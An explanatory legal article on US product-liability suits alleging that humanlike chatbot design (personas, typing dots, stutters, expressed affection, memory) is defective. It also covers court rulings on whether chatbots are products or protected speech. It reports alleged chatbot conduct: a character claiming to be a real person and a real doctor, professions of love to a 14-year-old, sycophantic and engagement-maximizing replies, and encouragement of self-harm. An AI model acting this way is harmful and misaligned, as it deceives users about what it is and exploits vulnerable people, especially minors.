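# Humanlike chatbot design as a product defect in US litigation

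## What do the plaintiffs say is defective about a humanlike chatbot?

Since October 2024, families in the United States have sued chatbot companies on the theory that a chatbot built to seem human is a defective product. The plaintiffs object to anthropomorphic design, meaning features that make software seem human, such as a persona, expressed feelings, verbal hesitations or a typing indicator. The early suits concern companion chatbots, which companies offer for ongoing personal, emotional or role-play conversation. Later suits concern ChatGPT, OpenAI's general assistant. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project (Tech Justice Law since 2026) have brought many of these cases. The claims described below are the plaintiffs' allegations.

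### The Garcia case

Character.AI is an app on which users chat with characters, which can be celebrities, fictional figures, or personas that other users describe in a few lines. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded its maker, Character Technologies, in 2021. Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Orlando, Florida, began using the app in April 2023, just after he turned 14. At the time, Apple's App Store listed it as suitable for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one named Daenerys. Over the following months he spent more time alone, quit a school basketball team and fell asleep in class. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024.

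His mother, Megan Garcia, filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in Orlando, on 22 October 2024. She sued the company, both founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. Google is a defendant because, Garcia alleges, it contributed money, staff and technology to the app, and in August 2024 it struck a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire the founders. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the court's order on the defendants' motions to dismiss, describes the humanlike features alleged in her amended complaint. A judge deciding such a motion, which asks the court to end a case early, assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

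### What makes a design defective

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if no one proves it was careless. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so it appears in every copy, unlike a manufacturing error in a single copy. In a separate claim, failure to warn, the plaintiff alleges that the manufacturer did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. Garcia pleads both design defect and failure to warn under strict liability, and again under negligence, which requires proof of carelessness.

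Courts have two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, judged against a feasible safer design. California accepts either test, and the parents who brought *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a ChatGPT case, plead both. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's risk-utility test has required the manufacturer to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury.

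In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test for design defects and declined to adopt one that requires plaintiffs to prove a safer alternative design. Plaintiffs may still offer such a design as evidence. Garcia's original complaint names neither test, but she could argue under either, because she alleges that the app is "not reasonably safe for ordinary consumers or minor customers" and lists alternative designs.

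### The humanlike features, one by one

Garcia begins her general argument with ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that convinced many people they were talking to a human psychotherapist. Researchers call the tendency to credit conversational machines with human intelligence the "ELIZA effect". Garcia alleges that Character Technologies knowingly exploited it. As evidence, she cites a Google paper, co-written by Shazeer and De Freitas, on an earlier chatbot model called LaMDA. The paper acknowledges that people extend social expectations to humanlike programs "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". Garcia argues that the technology didn't require the company to make its characters as humanlike as possible, and that the company did so because people would use the app longer and hand over more data.

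The smallest of the features is the typing indicator. While a user waits for a reply, the app shows the same three dots that a phone shows when a friend is typing. Software does not pause to choose its words, so Garcia says the dots are there to trick users into "feeling like there is a human on the other side". She proposes a chat window that has no dots and does not resemble a messaging app, but she does not say what users should see while they wait.

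The plaintiffs make a similar argument about hesitations. The characters' messages contain stutters and fillers such as "Uhm," "Mmmmmm," and "Heh," which carry no information in generated text. They allege that these give a false impression of thought and feeling, and that children are especially susceptible to it. The proposed redesign would remove hesitations, emotional language, emojis, openings such as "I think," and the pronouns "I" and "me." A related proposal would remove realistic voices, which Garcia believes Sewell used.

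Most of the case's emotional force comes from the chatbot's expressions of affection, but the complaint's section on humanlike design does not list them separately. They appear in its account of Sewell's conversations, in which the Daenerys character professed love and a wish to be with him, and seemed to remember him. Garcia alleges that a boy his age could not grasp that the character was not real. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a single day without the character. The design-defect claim describes the harm as attachment to a product "in a way that historically has only been for inter-personal relationships". Of the safer designs Garcia proposes, the general ban on expressions of emotion comes closest to addressing affection. She also proposes restricting the app to adults.

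Garcia also alleges that the company programmed characters to present themselves as real people, and that many or most of them deny being chatbots when a user asks. Her lawyers' team tested this in August 2024 with an account registered to a 13-year-old. The app recommended a character named "Mental Health Helper". When asked whether it was a real doctor, it answered, "yes I am a real person, I'm not a bot". The app displayed a line in small type stating that everything characters say is made up, but Garcia argues that the line is hard to see and that the characters contradict it. She proposes software that identifies itself as AI when a user asks, and more prominent disclaimers. This looks like the easiest of her proposals to defend, since it would correct a false statement of fact without changing the rest of the app.

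Sewell used at least two characters presented as therapists. One, described as a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy), had logged at least 27.4 million chats by August 2024. Garcia alleges that a real therapist would have recognised his symptoms and might have reported them, but that the character gave a child what passed for treatment. She lists unlicensed psychotherapy among the dangers of the design, but none of her proposed changes deals specifically with therapist characters, so she would have to rely on the proposed disclaimers, self-identification and age limit.

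The failure-to-warn claim is based on the same features. Garcia alleges that the company knew how humanlike chatbots affect minors and still let app stores present the product as suitable for 12-year-olds. She argues that the company could have recommended the app for adults only, because the rating rose to 17 and over in the summer of 2024. She also says she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the danger.

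### The typing indicator on its own

Suppose a plaintiff sued over the three dots alone and proposed a plain notice in their place, the word "Generating".

Under the consumer-expectations test, the dots are a defect if they made the app less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Phone users have learned that moving dots mean a person is typing, so the dots do suggest something false. But the test is about safety, and most adults on an app full of fictional characters would take the dots to mean that a reply is coming, which is true. The plaintiff could answer that an app rated for 12-year-olds has children among its ordinary users, and that children distinguish less firmly between a program and a person. That answer helps the plaintiff, but it doesn't show that being misled for a few seconds is dangerous.

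The risk-utility test is better for the plaintiff, at least at first. The typing dots are useful because they show that the app has not frozen, but the word "Generating" does that equally well and costs almost nothing. Compared with that alternative, the dots add only atmosphere, so even a small risk could outweigh their added benefit.

The plaintiff would struggle to show that this feature caused the injury. If the notice had appeared throughout Sewell's ten months of conversations and nothing else had changed, the Daenerys character would still have professed love, and other characters would still have denied being software. It is hard to believe that the dots made the difference. The LaMDA paper helps Garcia show what the founders knew, but it hurts the argument here, because if people respond socially to software even when they know what it is, a one-word reminder may change little. The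 same theory would also cover many customer-service chatbots, which show the same dots and are not considered dangerous.

Pleading the features together solves much of this problem, because each feature weakens a cue that might have corrected the impression left by another. If a user wonders whether the dots mean a person is typing and asks, the character denies being a bot. If the user still has doubts, the character's stutters and declarations of love may weaken them. The combination is a far more plausible cause of dependency than any one feature. In her design-defect claim, Garcia proposes an alternative that also treats the features as a group, which is to "disconnect anthropomorphizing features from their AI product".

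Including more humanlike features in the alleged defect strengthens the case on causation, but makes it harder to argue that a safer design would have taken almost nothing from users. Replacing the three-dot typing indicator with a word takes nothing from them, but a role-play app whose characters cannot use "I" or show feeling loses much of what people came for. The defendant can count that loss when the court weighs the design's benefits against its risks. A wide set of features also consists largely of words, which invites a free speech defence.

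### How later complaints changed the claim

The first follow-up to Garcia came on 9 December 2024, when two families sued in Texas over a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl, both living. *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024) repeats Garcia's section on humanlike design almost word for word, but adds that users "have nothing to do with" these features and that the features are "material to every bot". With this addition, the plaintiffs answer in advance the argument that whoever created a character is to blame for it.

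The Texas families also put the eight specific design changes, which Garcia had listed only as factual background, into the design-defect claim itself, probably because a Texas statute requires a plaintiff in a design case to prove a safer alternative. They alleged new kinds of harm, claiming that characters turned the boy against his parents and his church, and that one message treated killing his parents as an understandable response to limits on his screen time. They added legal claims under the federal children's privacy law and against Google for aiding and abetting. The families asked the court to take the app offline until the company could show that it had fixed the defects.

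Three more suits against Character Technologies and Google followed in mid-September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The Colorado complaints, as quoted in MLex's *Character Technologies, Google face claims over child safety in Colorado* (2025), repeat the Texas suit's phrase "a clear and present danger to American youth". They allege harm to "thousands if not millions" of children, where the Texas families had alleged thousands, and add psychosis to the list of injuries. One of the three complaints, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025), accuses the app's programmers of designing it to abuse children and then giving it a "safe for kids rating". Law360 reported that the two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over underage users. Since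 then, plaintiffs have developed the theory mainly in suits against OpenAI.

OpenAI presented a harder target, because it did not sell ChatGPT as a companion. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Courthouse News called it the first known wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Adam had started with questions about geometry and chemistry. His parents therefore had to explain how a homework tool became a confidant, and they did so by pleading features that barely figure in the Garcia complaint:

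- Memory. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, stored personal details from earlier chats, and OpenAI turned this on by default. The Raines allege that it used them to create "the illusion of a confidant".
- Sycophancy, or uncritical agreement and flattery. They quote OpenAI's own admission that the model leaned toward answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".
- Long engagement. The model allegedly favoured replies that kept a conversation going. By March 2025 Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and the traffic eventually passed 650 messages a day.

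Humanlike manner, in phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you", still plays a part in *Raine v. OpenAI*, but a smaller one. The design-defect claim does not list it separately but includes it among "engagement-maximizing features designed to create psychological dependency". That claim does not depend on ChatGPT passing as a person. Under the consumer-expectations test, the Raines argue that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "cultivate a trusted confidant relationship with a minor" and then encourage self-harm, an argument that treats the manner and the content as a single failure. In the warning claim, the Raines instead allege that imitated empathy hid the system's limits, so that users and parents could not see the danger for themselves.

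The plaintiffs suing OpenAI propose a more concrete safer design than Garcia does. They allege that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text and that OpenAI could have made it stop conversations about self-harm in the same way. If OpenAI already had this kind of safeguard, its feasibility is easier to show than that of a chatbot that never uses "I". But the safeguard targets dangerous content, so a court could find ChatGPT defective for lacking it without ruling on humanlike design.

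Seven more ChatGPT suits followed on 6 November 2025. In one of them, *Irwin v. OpenAI* (2025), Jacob Irwin sues in his own name, so these cases no longer all involve a child user or a bereaved family. The Superior Court of California's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), JCCP No. 5431, lists Irwin's suit and the Raines' among cases from San Francisco and Los Angeles. The order is part of a coordinated proceeding, a California procedure that puts similar cases from several counties before one judge.

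By mid-2026 other plaintiffs were using the Raines' complaint as a template. *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) has the same seven claims in the same order. Because Michael Lines is alive, *Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) omits the two claims that depend on a death. It adds negligent undertaking, the doctrine that anyone who takes on the task of protecting someone must do it with care. In July a woman injured in a Florida shooting extended the theory to injuries suffered by someone other than the user. Her federal complaint, the *Madison Askins Complaint* (2026), blames "sycophantic, emotionally validating, anthropomorphic" features for ChatGPT's alleged part in assisting the gunman.

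Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits in San Francisco on 16 October 2026 and expects them to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. The other two are on behalf of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are recovering from what the organisation describes as AI-induced psychosis. The claims it lists go beyond product law to include invasion of privacy, manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide. The Raines had already cited California's criminal ban on encouraging a suicide as one ground for their unfair-competition claim. A claim of encouragement depends on what the messages conveyed, so it could succeed even if a court found that a humanlike manner was not a defect.

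## Have courts accepted that a chatbot is a product?

One federal judge has partly accepted that a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let Megan Garcia's product claims go ahead where they concern how the company built the app, but not where they concern the ideas its characters express. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and the parties settled before a jury could test Garcia's allegations. OpenAI argues in California and Florida that ChatGPT is not a product.

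### Why plaintiffs plead design

Product law rarely covers ideas. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. A federal court in Connecticut rejected her product claim because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive ideas. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court treated a film cassette as a product, but not the ideas in the film. A parent who sued over a chatbot's sentences alone would probably lose for the same reason.

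Another difficulty is that courts have typically viewed software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out. Character Technologies argued against Garcia that product law cannot reach "a service like C.AI" or "intangible content and ideas" (quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026).

Plaintiffs also have to consider Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of material someone else provided. Because of it, a parent usually cannot sue a social network over a stranger's post. Lawyers got around it by suing over features the company itself had built. After a fatal car crash, for example, the parents in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court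 for the western states, let the case proceed.

Section 230 applies less clearly to chatbots than to social media, because the company's own model generates the replies. Conway did not discuss it in her order. A company could still try to invoke it for characters that users write, which is one reason for the Texas families to insist that users have no part in the humanlike features.

### The social media precedent

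The practice of pleading one feature at a time comes from the litigation over teenage social media addiction. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in Northern California, ruled on motions to dismiss claims against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The parties had argued about whether a whole platform is a product. She declined to decide that and instead examined each alleged defect separately, comparing it with tangible goods and with ideas and content. She allowed a claim over missing parental controls because such controls resemble the childproof cap on a medicine bottle. She also allowed claims over weak age verification and poor tools for reporting abuse. Section 230 blocked the claims over recommendation algorithms.

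Eight months earlier, in *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a California state judge had found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product". The judge considered the platform as a whole and did not decide whether its recommendation algorithms or newsfeeds might be products. The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look because the judges answered different questions.

In the social media litigation, a jury has since "applied product liability logic to algorithmic design", according to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*. In August 2026 state attorneys general reached a settlement with Meta that Bernard and Hendrix (2026) call a landmark in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Both developments put pressure on chatbot companies to settle, but neither binds a judge deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

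### What Judge Conway decided

Florida allows strict liability claims only over a "product", and Conway found no definition of the word to apply. The state's Supreme Court follows the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, which lists only tangible products as examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The newer Restatement (Third) also starts from tangible goods, but it includes electricity and other items if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods.

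In new circumstances, Florida's Supreme Court considers the purpose of strict liability and what other states have done. It used that method to extend strict liability to injured bystanders and to companies that lease out defective goods. Conway could therefore extend the law again.

Judge Conway agreed with the defendants that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, then turned to two cases about apps. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), the plaintiff alleged that the Lyft app had distracted a driver and caused a crash. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea in it. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), the plaintiff objected that a dating app had no age detection and displayed the nearest users first. A magistrate judge recommended treating those as design choices. That opinion carries less weight,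 as Conway acknowledged in a footnote, because the parties ended the case before the district judge adopted it.

Garcia had complained about both content and design. Conway gave the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide as examples of content. She contrasted them with four other complaints:

- The app does not confirm users' ages.
- It has no reporting mechanisms.
- Users cannot exclude indecent content.
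- The company programmed its characters to use human mannerisms.

Conway reasoned that even if the conversations themselves harmed Sewell, they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She concluded that Character.AI is a product "so far as" the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". This is the design-expression line, under which product law may cover how a company builds an app but usually not what the app conveys.

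Conway ruled that Character.AI's app is a product only for claims about its design. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law summarise the ruling too broadly, as a decision that the company's language model is a product.

### Did she rule on humanlike mannerisms?

Conway listed the chatbot's humanlike mannerisms alongside the missing age checks and reporting tools, although commentators tend to leave the mannerisms out. Earlier in the order, she identified the model's "anthropomorphic nature" as the defect alleged against Google. Later, when discussing the deception claim, she referred to the defendants' "anthropomorphic design decisions". A plaintiff can fairly cite all three passages as signs of how she saw the matter.

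But Conway was describing Garcia's complaints, and she didn't explain why she classed mannerisms as design. She never decided which of the four features satisfy her "so far as" condition. The age check was an easy case after *Grindr*, but nobody in *Lyft* or *Grindr* had complained that the software sounded human.

The example she chose makes the omission more serious. Her citation for "human mannerisms" is the paragraph of the complaint about stutters and sounds such as "Uhm", which are part of the generated text. Garcia calls these mannerisms "nonsubstantive" but says in the same sentence that the stuttering serves "to convey nervousness". A defence lawyer would argue that the stuttering is therefore expression, as it clearly is when a novelist gives a character a stutter to show nerves.

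### Three features on the line

An age check is the clearest example of a design feature because it operates before the conversation starts, and a court can decide whether the app needs one without reading any messages. A gambling site could use the same check for the same purpose.

The typing indicator is also design, though less obviously. The three dots belong to the chat window, they look the same whatever the character is about to write, and the company could remove them without changing a word of any message. A defendant could correctly answer that the dots convey that somebody is typing, but that message is about the state of the software, like a progress bar's. Conway mentions the dots in her account of the facts but does not cite the paragraph about them for her design list.

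An affectionate message is expression if the plaintiff objects to its words. The paragraphs that Conway cites as examples of content include exchanges in which the Daenerys character professed love. A plaintiff could instead object to the engineers' choices of training or instructions that made characters profess love so readily. But to find those choices defective, a jury would have to decide that declarations of love are dangerous, and it could hardly do that without judging what the declarations mean.

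The plaintiff would do better to argue that the app lacked a restriction, since by default it let a 14-year-old engage in romantic role-play. The company could fix that with an age check and a setting, and adults could still receive the same messages. But the plaintiff would then give up much of the claim that humanlike design is itself the defect.

### Does the line hold?

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Santa Clara University law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction between an app's defects and its expression "completely nonsensical". He argues that product liability applies to physical goods, so online content and services can never be products. He adds that an app's design is part of its developer's expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also doubts that courts can order fixes such as age checks,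 because he thinks the First Amendment forbids the government to require them online.

Intangible things can sometimes be products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher strictly liable for errors in a mushroom guide, but it distinguished earlier cases in which courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. The court compared a chart, which a pilot uses as a tool, to a compass. Parts of a chatbot app work as tools in the same sense.

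Goldman is right that a court has to discuss what the app does, but the same is true of a car with defective brakes. The more useful question is whether the plaintiff can prove the defect without asking a jury to condemn an idea. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes courts moving toward a practical inquiry of this kind, comparing the alleged defect with things product law already evaluates, such as warnings, defaults and safeguards. A missing age check is similar to a missing safeguard. The comparison weakens as the feature gets closer to the chatbot's words, and Goldman seems to have the better argument on affectionate messages.

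Conway's reasoning about causation also helps him. Any harmful message is possible only because of some design choice. If that were enough, a plaintiff could turn every complaint about content into one about design, and the mother in *Wilson* should have won, because any inspiration the game provided also depended on its design.

However, his point about age checks is out of date. A month after Conway's order, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). A general chatbot is a different case, but the First Amendment no longer rules out every mandatory age check.

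### Google's liability and the dismissed claim

Google asked Conway to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Under the Florida rule she applied, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the finished product and the combination created the defect.

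Conway said that Google would not be a component maker merely because it had published the technology behind LaMDA and Character Technologies had used something similar. But Garcia alleged that the founders first built the app's underlying model at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property, as well as the cloud services and specialised chips that the app needed to run. She alleged that the model's humanlike nature was a defect that led Sewell to read too much into its messages. Conway found these allegations enough to keep Google in the case. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrong, because Garcia alleged that Google's own research had revealed LaMDA's dangers.

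Goldman warns that under this reasoning, any company that supplies a language model for someone else's chatbot could be strictly liable for harm the chatbot causes. Google's alleged involvement was unusually close, so a supplier with only an ordinary licence could argue that it did not participate in the integration. That argument would not help if a court found the model itself defective. Most general-purpose models sound human, so how courts classify anthropomorphic design matters to their suppliers.

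Garcia lost one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Conway held that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, which typically requires offensive physical contact, and that it was also directed at Sewell when his mother was not present. Conway did not allow Garcia to replead the claim.

The negligence claims survived because Conway found that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. Their resulting duty of care does not depend on whether the app is a product. If a later court decides that chatbots are services, plaintiffs could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company was careless.

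### Settlement and bankruptcy

Goldman expected the defendants to challenge much of the order at summary judgment, when a judge looks at evidence as well as allegations. That will not happen, because Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case along with others. The settled suits concerned the suicides of two teenagers and other injuries, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

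The settlement is weak evidence that the companies expected to lose the legal argument. Chambers notes that a defendant with a winning legal argument may still have to hand over internal testing and risk assessments long before trial. Character Technologies announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Bankruptcy automatically pauses most suits against a company, so the next important ruling is more likely to come from a case against OpenAI.

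### Where the ChatGPT cases stand

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted a petition to coordinate twelve cases. OpenAI supported the petition, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son, opposed it. Murphy also barred further proceedings on challenges to the pleadings until a coordination trial judge took over. This delayed any ruling on a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss and the usual way to get an early answer on whether ChatGPT is a product.

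The proceeding had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026 and is now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI has argued in its filings that ChatGPT is a service. The families answer that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design choice. Focal News still describes whether ChatGPT is a product as a central question in the litigation.

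A related case is going ahead in federal court. The son of the woman in the First County Bank case also died, and his estate sued OpenAI separately, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains. OpenAI argued that the federal court should step aside because the two cases were "substantially similar", according to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing US product lability claims* (2026). Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026, finding too little overlap between the cases to justify a pause or dismissal, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. That decision concerned which court should hear the claims, and federal and state judges could still reach different answers about the same software.

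OpenAI would still face other legal claims if courts accepted that ChatGPT is a service. The insurer Nippon Life sued it in Illinois in March 2026. Epstein Becker Green explains that Nippon treats OpenAI as the provider of a service with professional obligations, and accuses ChatGPT of practising law without a licence. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight state attorneys general who sued in October 2026 mainly allege that claims of safety were unfounded, but they also cite the models' imitation of human emotion as evidence of manipulation.

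In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The plaintiffs can cite Conway's order, but it does not bind another district judge. OpenAI can also accept Conway's distinction and still argue that it should win. It says the shooter made criminal use of factual information, and a claim about the information in an answer is much closer to content than a claim about a missing age check.

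## Does the First Amendment protect a chatbot's humanlike manner?

No court has decided whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's humanlike manner. In the Garcia case, Judge Conway declined at an early stage to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech, and the case settled before she could return to the question. The same issue has since arisen in federal suits against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting.

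### How a private lawsuit can restrict speech

The First Amendment limits the government, but it can apply to Megan Garcia's private lawsuit because she needs a court, applying state law, to make the company pay. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that an Alabama libel award against the newspaper was an exercise of state power, so the First Amendment applied. The same reasoning extends to product liability, because having to pay whenever certain words cause harm discourages a company from using them much as a statutory ban would. Garcia also sought a court order that would have changed how the characters talk to users, as Clay Calvert's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025) points out. Such an order is closer to direct regulation than damages are.

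Courts have often rejected suits that blame entertainment for a death. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a federal court in Florida refused to hold television networks liable over a claim that a boy's addiction to violent programmes had led him to violence. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's songs had led to a 19-year-old's suicide. In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), a Texas federal court rejected a claim that a Tupac Shakur album had led to a killing. The judge warned that a duty to police recordings would leave only "the most bland, least controversial music" on sale.

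These precedents strongly favour the defence, but they don't all rest on the Constitution. When a mother blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* for her son's suicide in *Watters v. TSR* (1989), the trial court ruled for the game's maker under the First Amendment, but the appeals court upheld the ruling under ordinary injury law. One exception is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it meant to help criminals.

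### Character.AI's defence

Character Technologies argued that a win for Garcia would infringe the right of its millions of users to "engage in and receive protected speech", as quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Lawyers call this listeners' rights, meaning an audience's First Amendment interest in receiving speech, whoever or whatever produced it.

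In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' First Amendment rights and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. The decision helps chatbot companies because they can argue that users have a right to receive a chatbot's output even though the chatbot itself has no rights.

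Calvert, a First Amendment scholar who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, says the tactical appeal of relying on users' rights is that the court can avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman adds that the company also avoids calling itself the publisher, an admission that could hurt it in a defamation case. But he thinks the company gave up some of its best arguments to do this, and he is uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive speech when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and came to harm.

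The defence also has a legal gap, because Character Technologies never identified the speaker. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), a leading case on the rights of audiences, the Supreme Court wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker".

### What Judge Conway decided

In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Conway first considered whether Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights. A party to a lawsuit normally can't assert someone else's rights. Courts make an exception if the two have a close relationship and something hinders the other person from going to court, and they apply it generously to sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21.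 Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position and ruled that it could assert its users' rights.

The company then had to show that what its users received was speech. Here Conway said that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage". The defendants, she wrote, "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system that generates a chatbot's replies.)

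The defendants relied mainly on an analogy with video games, whose computer-controlled characters also talk to players. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. Conway replied that the defendants had to explain how a chatbot resembles a game in the respects that led the Court to protect games, and in her view they had not.

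Conway found more guidance in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts. The majority treated compiling other people's posts as expressive. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed but added a concurrence, a separate opinion that does not bind other courts. In her view, if people write an algorithm to delete posts that support a particular position, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. But if they "hand the reins" to an AI tool and ask it to remove whatever is "hateful", she was unsure whether any human had made such a choice. Conway wrote, without further explanation, that Character.AI's output "appears more akin to the latter".

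Conway refused to dismiss the case on speech grounds, but she did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, which left the main question open. Both sides have described the ruling as going further. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers listed among its takeaways that the outputs "are not protected speech". NetChoice, a technology trade group on the other side, also described the order as a ruling that the First Amendment does not protect AI output.

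Conway did not consider the company's own rights as a speaker, because it had not relied on them. She also did not say how strong a justification a court would need to impose liability if the output were speech. Her speech analysis treated the output as a whole, so she made no separate finding on stutters, declarations of love or claims to be human.

### What the critics say

Goldman makes the bluntest objection. He argues that "speech" means stringing words together, so Judge Conway could reasonably ask who was speaking but not whether there was speech. His definition plainly fits ordinary English, but it does not explain why the Constitution should protect words that no person chose, which was what troubled Conway. He also thinks Barrett's musings are a "slender reed" for Conway's conclusion.

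Calvert replies more carefully in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that chatbots use characters and dialogue, the same devices that earned games their protection in *Brown*. The Court was not persuaded there that interactive media are different, since printed choose-your-own-adventure stories had let readers direct the plot since 1969. Calvert also finds Barrett's concurrence a poor fit, because she was discussing the removal of other people's posts, while a chatbot produces new words. Conway's reliance on a passage about companies' editorial choices was also odd, because she had just accepted that the case was about users' rights.

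This last point is the most damaging criticism of the order. If listeners have rights of their own, it should matter less that no human chose each sentence. Conway could have answered with the "willing speaker" language from the Virginia case, but she didn't cite it. Calvert's use of *Brown* is less secure, because a person wrote every page of those adventure books and no one wrote the Daenerys character's replies to Sewell.

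In a June 2025 brief, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), a free speech group, tried to identify the human speakers behind a chatbot's output. It argues that developers express themselves when they select training material, reward some answers over others and fine-tune the model, and that users add their own expression through their prompts. FIRE compares the developer to the organisers of a parade. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organisers' choice of who could march because that choice shaped the parade's message.

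Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, made a similar argument without taking a position on who should win. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) points out that cable companies have speech rights in their choice of channels even though they don't control every word broadcast. One of its examples is the chatbot on X, which brought up allegations of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after programmers told it to emphasise them.

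That example shows developers speaking through a model, but it also shows the limit of the argument. X's programmers had chosen a message, while a company that trains a model to be warm has chosen a tone and may not know what the model will tell a given user. If the company claims the affectionate manner as its own expression, it will also struggle to blame users or unpredictable software for what the characters say.

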